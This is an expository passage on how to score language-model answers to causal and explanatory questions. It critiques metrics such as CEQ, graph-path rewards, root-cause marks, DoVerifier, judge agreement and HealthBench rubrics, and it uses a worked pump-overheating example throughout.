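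Answer A gets its point for a link that is true whichever valve was closed. An evaluator who thinks a wrong cause invalidates the rest of an answer could count links only if the answer names the right cause. A and C would then both score 0.

This kind of marking requires a reader who knows what happened. Researchers have tried to automate parts of it, but some of the resulting scores measure much less than their names suggest.

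### The e-CARE score

An early attempt measured how much an explanation strengthens a causal claim. Du, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *e-CARE*, collected 21,324 causal questions with explanations written by people. In one of them, Tom holds a copper block in a fire and burns his fingers, and the explanation is that copper conducts heat well. Their score for such explanations is

CEQ = cs(C, E | X) − cs(C, E)

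where C is the cause, E the effect, X the explanation and cs the estimated causal strength. To calculate cs(C, E | X), the evaluator adds the explanation to the text of the cause, then to the text of the effect instead, and keeps the higher result.

The estimate of strength comes from word counts in a large corpus. Each pair of a word from the cause and a word from the effect has the strength

count(both words) / (count(cause word) × count(effect word)^0.66)

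The evaluator adds up the strengths of all pairs and divides by the total number of words in the cause and the effect. If each has four words and the pairs add up to 0.8, cs is 0.8/8, or 0.10. If a four-word explanation then adds another 1.0, cs rises to 1.8/12, or 0.15. CEQ is the increase, 0.05.

Word order doesn't affect this calculation. "The pump ran dry, so it overheated" and "The pump overheated, so it ran dry" contain the same words, so they get the same CEQ. The score also can't show whether an answer identifies the right cause, because the evaluator supplies both the cause and the effect.

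CEQ had a correlation of 0.247 with human verdicts on whether an explanation was valid, compared with 0.032 for BLEU and 0.021 for ROUGE. This is an improvement, but the correlation is still weak and accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the verdicts. Explanations by GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had an average BLEU score of 32.0, close to the 35.5 for explanations written by people, yet people accepted only 20% of GPT-2's explanations and 89.5% of the human ones. CEQ also gave a slightly positive score to a false explanation, in which GPT-2 explained a doctor's advice to eat foods with vitamin C by calling the vitamin an amino acid.

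### Rewards based on graph paths

A path through a knowledge graph supplies the intermediate steps that e-CARE's score lacks. In *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, Kansal and Jha (2026) generated multiple-choice medical questions from such paths. They used the same paths to reward a model during reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward answers more likely. They compared this path reward with an overlap reward, the Jaccard index between the words in the model's reasoning and the words in a stronger model's reasoning. They point out that the overlap reward encourages a model to mention the right entities and mechanisms without verifying the connections between them.

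The path reward has the same weakness. If T(r) is the set of tokens in the model's reasoning and T(P) the set of tokens in the names of the entities on the path, then

coverage = |T(r) ∩ T(P)| / |T(P)|

path reward = min(1.2 × coverage + 0.3 × m, 1.5)

where m is 1 if at least two tokens match and 0 otherwise. A separate penalty lowers the reward for repetitive text. No term in the formula depends on relations or their direction. (Kansal and Jha's outline of the algorithm mentions checking triples, but the formula doesn't include this.)

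Suppose the pump's path consists of "suction valve", "dry running" and "overheating", five tokens in total. C contains all five and gets the maximum reward of 1.5. A contains "valve" and "dry", so it gets 1.2 × 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.78. B contains none of them and gets 0. The reward is in effect measuring entity coverage again, and it ranks the three answers almost exactly backwards.

The training results don't clearly favour paths over overlap either. The table gives the percentage of test questions that an 8-billion-parameter model answered correctly after reinforcement learning alone. All runs included a reward for the right final answer, and in the last column it was the only reward.

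| Training questions | With path reward | With overlap reward | Right answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 67.5 | 68.0 | 69.4 |
| 10,000 | 64.2 | 65.7 | 67.6 |
| 24,660 | 68.4 | 65.8 | 70.2 |

The path reward beat the overlap reward only on the largest training set, and rewarding the right answer alone beat both every time.

The path reward did better when the model had first learned from worked answers. That training alone gave an accuracy of 70.9%. Reinforcement learning with a heavy penalty for wrong answers raised this to 79.5%, and adding the path reward raised it to 82.2%. Kansal and Jha didn't test the overlap reward by itself in this setting, so they can't say which of the two rewards is better here. The gain of 2.7 points is also less certain than it looks, because combining the path reward with an ordinary reward for right answers gave only 68.0%. Such large differences between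 similar set-ups suggest that repeated runs might differ by several points.

A 14-billion-parameter model trained with the combined reward answered 83.6% of questions correctly, against 76.0% for one trained only on worked answers. The gain was largest, at 11.1 points, on questions built from five-step paths, although no training path had more than three steps. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the path reward from that of the penalty for wrong answers. It also measures whether the model chose the right option, not whether its explanation was sound.

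Even a score that checked relations would need a causal path to check against. One of the medical paths goes from Ewing's sarcoma, a bone cancer, through brain tumours and the drug hydroxycarbamide to pregnancy, using relations such as "may treat" and "may contraindicate". These relations may all be true, but they don't describe one thing causing the next.

### Separate marks for location, type and path

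Cloud software allows a stricter test, because the true cause of a failure is often recorded. It consists of many services that call one another, so a fault in one can appear as errors in another. Root-cause analysis means finding where the fault began.

Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026), in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, gave six open models the alerts from recorded faults in two systems, MicroSS and Online Boutique, and access to a knowledge graph of the components. For each fault, a model had to propose three ranked hypotheses, each with a location, a fault type and the path by which the fault spread. There were four marks:

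- location accuracy, for the component where the fault began;
- type accuracy, for the kind of fault;
- hypothesis accuracy, which requires both to be right;
- path validity, which requires every step of the path to exist in the graph.

The table shows the share of faults for which at least one of the three hypotheses earned the mark. In some runs the model processed all the data in a single pass, and in others it could look things up, either step by step or after making a plan.

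| System | Model | Location | Type | Both | Valid path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroSS | Llama 3.3, with a plan | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| MicroSS | Qwen 3 32B, single pass | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| MicroSS | Random guessing | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.06 | – |
| Online Boutique | Llama 3.3, step by step | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.017 | 0.73 |
| Online Boutique | Qwen 3 32B, step by step | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.088 | 0.30 |
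| Online Boutique | Random guessing | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.004 | – |

On Online Boutique, Llama 3.3 gave a valid path for 73% of faults but the right location and type for under 2%. A valid path only has to follow connections in the graph, so it need not be the path the fault took. Answer A would pass the same test, since the discharge valve is connected to the pump.

Averaging the four marks would hide this. On MicroSS, the average would be 0.53 for Llama and 0.42 for Qwen, although Qwen identified more of the faults. Even the separate marks don't show how often a model got everything right. Llama's 0.29 and 0.78 imply only that between 7% and 29% of its lists contained both a right hypothesis and a valid path, possibly in different hypotheses. To measure how often a model gives a complete explanation, an evaluator has to count the individual hypotheses that pass every check.

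Riddell and colleagues also had GPT-5 search 3,073 records of the models' work for 16 kinds of reasoning failure. Several of these break the conditions for a good answer. "Confused provenance" means blaming the component that showed the symptom. "Temporal misordering" means inferring a causal direction that contradicts the order of events, and "spurious causal attribution" means claiming a causal relation that neither the alerts nor the graph supports. On average, each record contained about five kinds of failure.

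Oddly, models that confused a symptom with its source were more likely to have a right answer somewhere in their list of hypotheses. Riddell and colleagues attribute this to how the marks were combined. A list counted as right if any hypothesis was right and as flawed if any was flawed, and models often added weak second and third guesses because the task required three. Marking each hypothesis separately would avoid this problem.

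### What was wrong with the faulty part

Naming the faulty part doesn't explain what was wrong with it. Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, therefore mark a root cause's name and its condition separately. A judge first compares the names of the causes with a reference list, which includes aliases, and calculates precision, recall and F1. For each cause that the model named correctly, the judge then marks the condition:

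- 1 if it means the same as the reference;
- 0.5 if it is similar but lacks an important detail, such as "configuration updated" when the update switched on a particular feature;
- 0 if it is wrong or missing.

The condition score is the average of these marks, or 0 if the model named no cause correctly.

In the pump example, "the suction valve leaked" would earn the mark for the name but none for the condition. B would get full marks for both if the list included "inlet" as an alias, and A would get none.

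Jha and colleagues used these marks to compare two kinds of diagnostic agent, with several models, on 35 incidents. In nine of ten combinations of agent and model, the condition score was 1.4 to 9.1 percentage points lower than the recall for names. With GPT-5.1 and their own agent, for example, recall was 88.6% and the condition score was 83.0%. So, at least in these incidents, an agent that found the right component usually also identified what had gone wrong there.

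Neither mark covers the links between cause and effect. In one incident, a changed setting caused a customer simulator to send far more requests, which overloaded the service that received them. An answer could identify the setting and the change, invent the rest of the explanation and still get full marks.

### Checking formal causal expressions

The strictest check is a proof, which is possible when the answer is a formula. The usual notation distinguishes observing a condition from causing it. P(overheating | valve closed) is the probability of overheating among pumps whose valve is closed, and P(overheating | do(valve closed)) is the probability of overheating if someone closes the valve.

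The notation also shows the direction of causation. Closing the suction valve makes overheating more likely, but heating the pump with a torch doesn't close the valve. P(valve closed | do(overheating)) is therefore the same as P(valve closed), even though seeing an overheated pump is a reason to suspect that the valve is closed.

Formulas that look different can be equivalent. If the valve affects the temperature only by making the pump run dry, then

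P(overheating | do(dry running), do(valve closed)) = P(overheating | do(dry running))

because once someone has made the pump run dry, the valve makes no further difference. The equation would fail if the valve could also heat the pump in some other way. Whether two formulas are equivalent thus depends on the causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects.

He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Correctness in LLM Causal Reasoning via Symbolic Verification*, built a program called DoVerifier to test for this. It starts from one formula and applies every rule that the graph permits, then does the same with each result, until it reaches the other formula or a limit on the number of steps. Besides the ordinary laws of probability, it uses the three rules of do-calculus, which allow it to:

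1. add or remove an observation;
2. replace an action with an observation, or the reverse;
3. add or remove an action.

Each rule applies only if certain variables are independent in a modified version of the graph. If DoVerifier accepts an answer, the sequence of steps proves that the two formulas are equivalent in the original graph.

He and colleagues tested it on answers to CLadder, a set of causal questions with formulas as references. The table shows the percentage of answers that each method accepted. String matching accepted an answer only if its formula was the same as the reference after some tidying. The judge was GPT-4o.

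| Model that answered | DoVerifier | String matching | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 94 | 58 | 80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 90 | 88 | 66 |
| Gemma 7B | 84 | 80 | 58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73 | 57 | 60 |

DoVerifier accepted answers that string matching had rejected for their form, and these made up 36% of all Mistral's answers. The judge accepted only 66% of the answers from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, although 88% were identical to the reference, so at least 22% of all the answers were exact matches that it rejected. He and colleagues suspect that showing the judge the causal graph caused these errors.

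In a separate test on more than 10,000 pairs of equivalent formulas, DoVerifier recognized every pair as equivalent. The test included no pairs that differed in meaning, so it couldn't measure how often DoVerifier wrongly accepts such pairs.

A proof is reliable only if its graph is correct. On CLadder, the models that answered the questions also supplied the graphs, so a wrong answer could pass if its graph left out or reversed an arrow. Applying the method to ordinary prose would also require translating each sentence into a formula, which is easy on CLadder because it has a fixed set of variables and a narrow format. Recent models already answer nearly all of CLadder correctly, so the method's advantage over string matching would probably be small there and larger on bigger graphs, where one answer can take many more forms.

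### Agreement between judges and people on causal chains

Most explanations are prose, so in practice a person or a model judge has to grade the causal chain. Porbeck, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity*, tested how well model judges do this with explanations of software failures. GPT-5-mini wrote 24 explanations, three for each of eight bugs. Twelve people, mostly computer science students, read a short description of the true cause and passed or failed each explanation on four criteria. Three models then judged the same explanations. The table gives averages over the three models.

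| Criterion | Agreement with people | Passed by people | Passed by judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the problem | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Gives a clear causal chain | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Suggests usable next steps | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Is brief | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.90 |

The pass rates are evidence against Porbeck and colleagues' conclusion that judges are a reliable substitute for people on the first three criteria. A judge that passed every explanation would have agreed with people 78% of the time on the causal chain, more often than the real judges did. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, can be calculated from the published figures. It is about 0 for all three judges on the causal chain and between 0.06 and 0.16 on identifying the problem.

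The study contained almost no broken causal chains, so that result doesn't prove that the judges can't recognize one. The published figures imply that at least half of the participants passed each of the 24 explanations on the first three criteria. Participants were unanimous about the causal chain for only four explanations, so much of the disagreement was about how strictly to mark acceptable work. A fair test would need explanations with links deliberately removed or reversed.

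Porbeck and colleagues also checked whether better explanations led to better repairs. They scored explanations from 0 to 6 on these four criteria plus readability and references to the code, then gave them to a model that tried to fix the bug. In the largest set of runs with DeepSeek-V3.2, 89% of fixes passed the test when the explanation scored in the top quarter and 34% when it scored in the bottom quarter, compared with 50% when the model had no explanation.

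A bad explanation may therefore be worse than none, as one would expect from an answer like A. But the quarters mix explanations of 12 different bugs, and some bugs are probably easier both to explain and to fix. Comparing good and bad explanations of the same bug would show how much of the difference comes from the explanations.

### How much explanation is enough

One objection to marking links is that no fixed list suits every reader, since an engineer needs fewer links than a newcomer. Any chain can also go further back, to why the valve was closed, or into finer detail, such as how friction heats a dry seal.

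How far back to go depends mostly on what the reader wants to do. Porbeck and colleagues expect that an explanation of a failure will identify what would have to change for the failure to disappear. Jha and colleagues give the example of a database that runs out of memory because a flash sale has sent extra traffic through three other services. The lack of memory looks like the root cause, but restarting the database would help only until the memory filled up again. Their agent may call a component the origin only if something changed there before the incident and that change explains the incident. "P-101 ran dry" is true, but it fails this test as the lack of memory does, because acting on it would leave the valve closed.

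By that rule, the pump's causal chain starts at the valve. Someone investigating how the plant trains its staff would need a different reference answer, with a chain that starts earlier, at the person who closed the valve.

How much detail an answer needs depends on what the reader knows, but this affects only which links the answer may leave out. An evaluator marking for engineers could require just the cause, so "Its suction valve was closed" would get one point out of one. Newcomers also need both links, so for them the same answer would get one out of three. A names the wrong valve for either reader, so it gets zero out of one for engineers and one out of three for newcomers. A reversed link is also wrong for both.

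The objection is therefore a good reason to choose the required links before marking, with a particular reader in mind, but not to stop checking them. The evaluator should also tell the judge who the reader is, since a judge with knowledge of pumps may fill in a link that the answer left out and fail to mark it as missing.

### Causes that go beyond the evidence

An answer can also claim too much. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces*, using data on college students' activity, sleep and mood from phones and other sensors. They picked days when a student was well below their own recent average on one of these measures and asked three models to explain why. Nobody knew the true cause, so there was no reference answer, but the evaluators could still check whether the data supported the explanation.

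They use the term epistemic overreach for an explanation that implies more than the evidence can justify. The implied claim may still be true. A student who slept badly may well have been stressed, but a record of hours slept doesn't show stress.

A judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered 16 yes-or-no questions about each of 14,922 explanations. They cover unsupported causes, missing data that the explanation doesn't acknowledge, excessive certainty, errors in timing and unjustified diagnoses. The score is

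overreach = number of "yes" answers / 16

The models often described the unusual day correctly but then attributed it to stress, fatigue or social withdrawal without enough evidence. These unsupported explanations were a bigger problem than errors in timing. Each model explained the same day with three amounts of data, the largest of which could include phone use, location and academic calendars, but more data didn't reliably reduce unsupported explanations. Telling the models to keep to the evidence and admit gaps reduced them to varying degrees across models, but didn't eliminate them.

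Two of the researchers marked 100 of the explanations by hand. They agreed on 86.3% of individual questions, but on only 75% of explanations when judging whether there was any overreach. These figures compare the two researchers with each other, so they show that the questions are fairly clear but not that the judge answered them correctly.

The 0-to-1 scale can make a serious fault look small. Suppose the data show only a short night and a model writes, "You slept badly because you were anxious about an exam." A judge might mark this for an unsupported cause, an assumed context, overstated certainty and an inferred state of mind. The score would be only 4/16, or 0.25, even though the data don't support the explanation. The answers to the individual questions are more informative than the total.

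In the pump example, "An operator closed the suction valve by mistake" would be overreach if the plant's records show only that the valve was closed. Someone may have closed it on purpose, or the valve may have failed. The reference answer doesn't settle this, so whoever marks the answer needs to see the records too.

A strict marker could even fault B. One of the 16 questions is whether the explanation introduces a mechanism that isn't observable in the evidence, and Zhu and colleagues told their judge not to use outside knowledge. If cooling isn't in the records, B's statement that flow carries heat away would count against it, although this is ordinary engineering knowledge. For technical questions, it makes more sense to allow general knowledge that connects recorded events and to penalize only the inclusion of unrecorded events. C would get a perfect score of 0 under either rule because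 it contains no causal claims.

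## When a rubric is needed and how to write one

Whether to use an exact check, a judge's comparison with the reference answer, or a rubric depends on how much correct answers to the question can vary.

| Right answers to the question | Method | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Have a standard form, or forms that a program can convert to it | Exact or symbolic check | "At what pressure, in bar, does the safety valve open?" |
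| Give one short fact in many possible wordings | Judge decides only whether the answer means the same as the reference | "Which valve was closed?" |
| Differ in content, become wrong through one small error, or have to hold together as an explanation | Rubric | "Why did pump P-101 overheat?" |

An evaluator can often move a question up the table by rewording it, but this changes what the question tests. A model that can name the closed valve may still be unable to explain why the pump got hot.

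### Exact and symbolic checks

An exact check compares the answer with the stored one after removing differences such as extra spaces. A symbolic check also accepts mathematically equal expressions, such as "1/2" and "0.5". Both usually err by rejecting right answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of automatic checking. On mathematics questions, at least 99% of the answers that rule-based checkers accepted were right, but the checkers rejected 7% to 14% of right answers on average. On general science questions, they rejected 42% to 65% of right answers.

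Lists and free text cause the most trouble for rule-based checkers. In *General-Reasoner* (2025), a rule-based checker accepted only 22.2% of 50,000 answers that Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct, while a model trained to check answers accepted 78.7%. In an example from *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025), the right answer was two lists of four numbers. A model found both lists but marked each as a separate final answer, and two of three rule-based checkers rejected its response.

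A checker's settings also affect which answers it accepts. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were the reference written in another form. One checker also accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more.

It therefore makes sense to accept the answers that pass an exact check and send only the rejected ones to a judge. Few of the accepted answers will be wrong, and a model that ignores the requested format won't lose marks for correct answers.

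### Asking only whether the answer matches

A judge with a narrow task can grade short answers that vary in wording. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) gave a judge the question, the reference and a model's answer, and asked only whether the answer matched the reference, a method they call answer matching. The judge doesn't have to decide whether the answer is true, which is often much harder.

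They first tested it on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, where a symbolic checker supplied the correct verdicts. They used Scott's pi to measure agreement with the checker because, like Cohen's kappa, it corrects for chance. DeepSeek v3, a model with 671 billion parameters, reached 0.72 without the reference answer and 0.98 with it. A model with 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97 with the reference answer.

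The results were similar on GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, two harder tests of science and general knowledge, where people marked the answers. Recent models that saw the reference answer agreed with a human rater about as well as two raters agreed with each other. Without the reference, even the strongest models did worse, and more than 80% of their errors came from accepting wrong answers.

This comparison favours answer matching somewhat, because the human raters also marked by comparing answers with the reference. A wrong reference would have misled both the raters and the judge. Chandak and colleagues also removed more than half of the questions, keeping only those that had a single right answer and were specific enough to answer without a list of options. They didn't test whether a model could fool the judge by giving several answers, one of which might match the reference.

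Checking an answer directly is sometimes easier than comparing it with a reference. If the task is to draw any network that contains a loop, a program can check for the loop. Comparing the drawing with one reference network is harder and would reject other valid networks.

Answer matching would be a poor choice for the pump question. B, the best answer, doesn't mention a valve and adds a point about cooling, so it isn't clear whether it "means the same" as the reference. The answer "Its suction valve was closed" gives the cause but leaves out the rest. If a careful person would hesitate to say whether an answer matches the reference, the question needs a rubric.

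### Similarity as a first filter

According to hamel.dev's *Are similarity metrics (BERTScore, ROUGE, etc.) useful for evaluating LLM outputs?* (2025), generic similarity scores aren't useful for marking answers in most AI applications. The page recommends studying the errors an application makes and writing a pass-or-fail check for each kind. For example, a similarity score wouldn't catch an estate agents' assistant offering viewings that aren't available, which ordinary code can detect, or confusing one type of client with another, which takes a judge. This advice comes from practitioners' experience rather than measurement, but it fits the weak correlations that researchers have found on long answers. The page makes exceptions for search, where similarity helps find relevant passages, and for measuring how varied a model's outputs are.

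Similarity can still be useful as a first filter because it takes little compute. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) used it this way to find which criteria in an expert's rubric also appeared in a list written by a model. One task had 73 expert criteria and 362 from the model, or 26,426 possible pairs. Embeddings were used to find the six closest candidates for each expert criterion, and a judge examined only those 438 pairs. The judge decided whether each pair matched in meaning, so high similarity alone could not produce a match. The method can miss a match that isn't among the closest six.

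A filter for answers should follow the same rule and never accept an answer because it is similar to the reference. It can set aside replies that are clearly off topic, as long as someone reads a sample of the replies it removes. String overlap is a bad filter for explanations. On the pump question, B has the lowest token F1 of the three answers, so any cutoff that removed C would also remove B.

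### Writing the items

To write a rubric, the evaluator lists what a correct answer must include for its intended reader and turns each part into an item that a judge can mark yes or no. "Explains the cause correctly and clearly" is a poor item because an explanation can be correct without being clear. *Ask, Don’t Judge* splits broad criteria into separate yes-or-no questions, and its method matched or beat earlier judge methods on three established test sets. The method also shows which questions an answer failed.

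The pump rubric has three items, each worth one point.

| Item | A: wrong valve | B: correct explanation | C: explains nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A closure at the inlet shut off the liquid | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The pump lost its liquid | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| That loss caused the heat | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 2 | 3 | 0 |

B gets full marks even though it shares few words with the reference. C gets nothing because it says only that a report mentions dry running, not that the pump ran dry. A's two points are harder to defend. The check of causal links gave A only one point out of three because its second point required the right valve. The rubric's second item covers only the loss of liquid, which A states correctly.

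Each rubric item has to be a claim. If the evaluator had instead written "mentions P-101", "mentions the suction valve", "mentions dry running" and "mentions overheating", C would get four out of four, A three and B one. The rubric would then require a judge but only measure entity coverage again.

Some published rubrics contain items that an incorrect answer can satisfy. One item in *ResearchQA* (Yifei, Chang and colleagues, 2025) is whether the response discusses the correlation between how often terms occur in training data and how well a model reasons with numbers. A response that got the direction of the correlation wrong would still satisfy this item. A better item would state the direction.

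### Errors that disqualify an answer

The rubric needs a disqualifying item for answers like A, such as "blames a wrong cause, for example the discharge valve". If the judge marks it yes, the answer's total becomes 0. A then drops from two points to zero, and B keeps its three. The item also disqualifies an answer that blames "the suction or the discharge valve", which could otherwise get full marks by naming both.

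Subtracting points is less reliable. A one-point penalty would leave A with 1/3, and it would take a two-point penalty to bring A down to 0. In a longer rubric, a wrong answer can get more points elsewhere, so the penalty has to increase with the rubric's length.

Averaging hides serious errors in the same way. *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026) uses a seven-part rubric in which numerical accuracy carries 16.7% of the weight, so an answer that got every number wrong and everything else right would score 83%. The rubric therefore records critical failures separately. In *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026), the judge distinguishes claims that an answer contradicts from claims that it leaves out, but an answer that states half of the required claims and contradicts the other half still scores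 0.5, which would be too lenient where an error could lead an engineer to open the wrong valve.

Wording a fault as a merit also changes the score. Suppose the item about a wrong cause is worth two points.

- "Blames a wrong cause" (−2) gives B 3/3, and A and C both 0/3.
- "Does not blame a wrong cause" (+2) gives B 5/5, and A and C both 2/5.

With the second wording, C gets 0.40 for an answer that explains nothing. *PRBench* (2025), a set of expert rubrics for law and finance, addresses this with a second score that adjusts for the lowest total possible on each question. If the adjustment sets the lowest total to 0 and the highest to 1, both wordings give the same score, but C then gets 0.40 under both. For questions where an empty answer could earn partial credit, it is better to write criteria that describe the faults themselves and leave the score unadjusted.

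### Setting the points

Essential items should carry more points than useful extras, but elaborate weighting adds little. In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared different ways of combining the same verdicts on the same items. With simple weights from 1 to 5, two judges picked the better of two answers 73.2% and 73.0% of the time. With the three more complicated schemes, they did so between 71.3% and 73.3% of the time. The simple scheme also used weights, so these results aren't evidence that all items should count equally.

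The number of items on a theme can matter more than the points for each one. If the pump rubric had six one-point items on style and three on the cause, style would account for two thirds of the score. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), which has 129 criteria for financial spreadsheets, prevents this by giving each category a fixed share of the total, so adding items to a category splits its share further but doesn't increase it.

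### What the reference is for

A rubric should also specify how the judge may use the reference answer. In the pump rubric, the items come from the reference, and the judge marks the answer against those items, not against the reference's wording or length. B's remark about cooling is true but isn't in the reference, so it neither raises nor lowers B's score.

A rubric matters most when there are several good ways to reach a conclusion. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, give credit for a different but medically valid line of reasoning if it covers the same necessary decisions. They still require criteria written for each case, because a general rubric can't specify which finding or omission matters for a particular patient. Nobody has yet tested their rubric for agreement between raters.

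Once the points are set, the usual score is

score = points earned / total of the positive points

with 0 for any disqualified answer.

### Trying the items on sample answers

A rubric item can look sensible and still fail to separate good answers from bad ones. Qian and colleagues compared two ways to prevent this. In the first, they told the model writing the rubric to produce items that were valid, separated good answers from bad and led different judges to the same verdict. In the second, they tested candidate items on six sample answers, ranging from strong to weak, and kept the items that worked.

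The instructions alone barely changed how the items behaved. Trying the items out helped more, but 17.8% of those chosen only by their results weren't valid requirements of the task. An item may separate the samples by an accidental feature such as length. Checking validity first and then trying the items out gave the best average accuracy, 49.9%, compared with 48.1% for items written without either step. With 750 pairs of answers, this gain could be due to chance. There is better evidence that the method picks more useful items than that it improves the final verdicts.

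Showing the judge each item's heading helps when a rubric is long. Qian and colleagues edited good answers so that they failed particular rubric items, then asked two judges to identify exactly those items. Showing the headings raised accuracy by 0.5 to 4.3 percentage points in all six comparisons. Letting the judge skip every item under a heading that seemed fine lowered accuracy in all six, because wrongly passing a heading meant missing every failed item under it.

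### HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, applies weighted rubrics on a large scale. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that it has 5,000 health conversations and that 262 physicians with experience in 60 countries helped develop it. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports 48,562 criteria, about ten per conversation.

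Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and a judge marks it as met or not met. The score is the sum of the points for the criteria met, divided by the total positive points. Each criterion also belongs to one of five groups (accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication and following instructions), so an evaluator can report each group separately.

In one conversation, shown in *OPD Before RL* (2026), a user has neck pain from leaning over a phone. Three of the criteria are:

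- gives instructions for relieving the strain and improving posture (+9);
- suggests texting less and calling more (+6);
- does not advise seeing a professional if symptoms such as numbness develop (−5).

If these were the only criteria, an answer that gave only good posture advice would score (9 − 5)/15, or 0.27. Adding a sentence about when to see a doctor would raise the score to 9/15, or 0.60.

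Even the largest penalty doesn't disqualify an answer. *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) reproduces the 14 criteria for judging answers about a woman in labour at a rural health post that has no surgery unit. The positive criteria add up to 75 points. The other five criteria are faults, and one of them deducts 10 points for advice to pull strongly on the baby's head if the shoulders get stuck. An answer that met every positive criterion but gave this advice would score 65/75, or 0.87. An evaluator checking whether a model is safe should therefore count such faults separately.

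The opposite problem occurs when two criteria cover the same omission. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) shows four criteria for a question about a patient who has haemophilia, a disorder that prevents normal clotting, and is still bleeding after treatment. An answer earns 10 points for telling the user at the start to call for help, and loses 10 for failing to direct the user to emergency help. The other two criteria are worth 7 and 8 points. An answer that mentioned fluids but not emergency help earned 7 points and lost 10, so it scored −3 out of a possible 25, or −0.12. Without the duplicate penalty, it would have scored 0.28. The doubling may be deliberate for something this urgent, but a single criterion with more points would make the weight easier to see.

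Evaluators also differ in how they treat negative scores. Ravichandran and colleagues raise each negative score to 0 before averaging. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes averaging the original scores and then limiting the result to the range 0 to 1. For two answers that score −0.5 and 0.7, the first method gives 0.35 and the second gives 0.10. Published HealthBench scores are comparable only if they were calculated using the same rule.

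OpenAI has since released a successor, HealthBench Professional, for medical professionals' clinical tasks. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026) reports that at least three physicians reviewed every example.

Writing separate criteria for every question takes a lot of work, so Dhole and Agichtein tested whether it helps. They checked whether several Qwen models, acting as judges, would prefer a physician's answer to a bad one. The judges did best with criteria written for the question, and worse with general criteria or none. General criteria often produced ties because both answers met them. However, the test was fairly easy because the bad answers came from a model that had followed the rubrics of unrelated questions. Criteria for the right question would make such answers easy to spot. Answers with one subtle error would be a harder test.

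### DeCE

A single total score can't show whether an answer lost points for leaving something out or for adding something unsupported. *Beyond Pointwise Scores* (Yu, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) presents DeCE, a method that measures these separately. DeCE isn't specific to one field, but Yu and colleagues tested it on legal questions, whose reference answers separate required information from information that is merely helpful.

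For recall, a model turns the required information into yes-or-no criteria, and a judge counts how many the answer meets. For precision, the judge splits the answer into claims and counts how many the whole reference supports. In one example, about medical malpractice suits in Minnesota, an answer met three of four criteria, and the reference supported four of its six claims. Recall was 0.75 and precision 0.67. Yu and colleagues combine them in a score that gives recall more weight:

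F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

The example gets 0.73.

Lawyers marked five models' answers to 20 questions, 100 in total, for the same two qualities. The table gives each automatic score's correlation with the lawyers' F2.

| Method | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|
| DeCE | 0.78 |
| GPTScore | 0.48 |
| G-Eval | 0.42 |
| RAGChecker | 0.38 |
| Judge giving one score from 0 to 4 | 0.35 |
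| BLEU | 0.12 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.11 |

GPTScore and G-Eval used the same judge model and reference as DeCE and also scored precision and recall, but they had no list of requirements for each question, so the comparison is good evidence that such a list helps. The correlation of 0.78 probably overstates how well DeCE measures quality in general, because the lawyers, like DeCE, marked whether answers met criteria and made supported claims. A lawyer's overall opinion of an answer might also depend on its argument or style, which DeCE doesn't measure. Only one lawyer marked each answer, and 20 questions is a small sample. Thomson Reuters, the company behind DeCE, still describes the method and reports the same correlation in *Thomson* (2026).

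Recall is more trustworthy than precision because it correlated more strongly with the lawyers' marks (0.80 compared with 0.69). Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 had a median recall near 1 but a median precision of about 0.42. As Yu and colleagues acknowledge, a legal question often has valid authorities that the reference doesn't list, and citing one of them lowers precision. The low precision therefore doesn't mean that most of the two models' claims were false.

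The pump answers show the same weakness. B makes three claims, and the reference supports two of them but doesn't mention the third, which is about cooling. A also makes three, and the reference supports all except the one about the discharge valve. Both have a precision of 0.67, so the cooling claim, B's most useful, lowers its precision as much as A's error lowers A's. B still scores higher, with an F2 of 0.91 against 0.67, because it meets all three items of the rubric and A meets two.

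### Rubrics written by models

A model can write a rubric much faster than an expert, but the rubric's quality depends heavily on the material the model has. DeCE's criteria came from expert answers and needed little correction. Experts who reviewed all 979 of them changed 11.95%, discarded 0.7% and added 2.0%.

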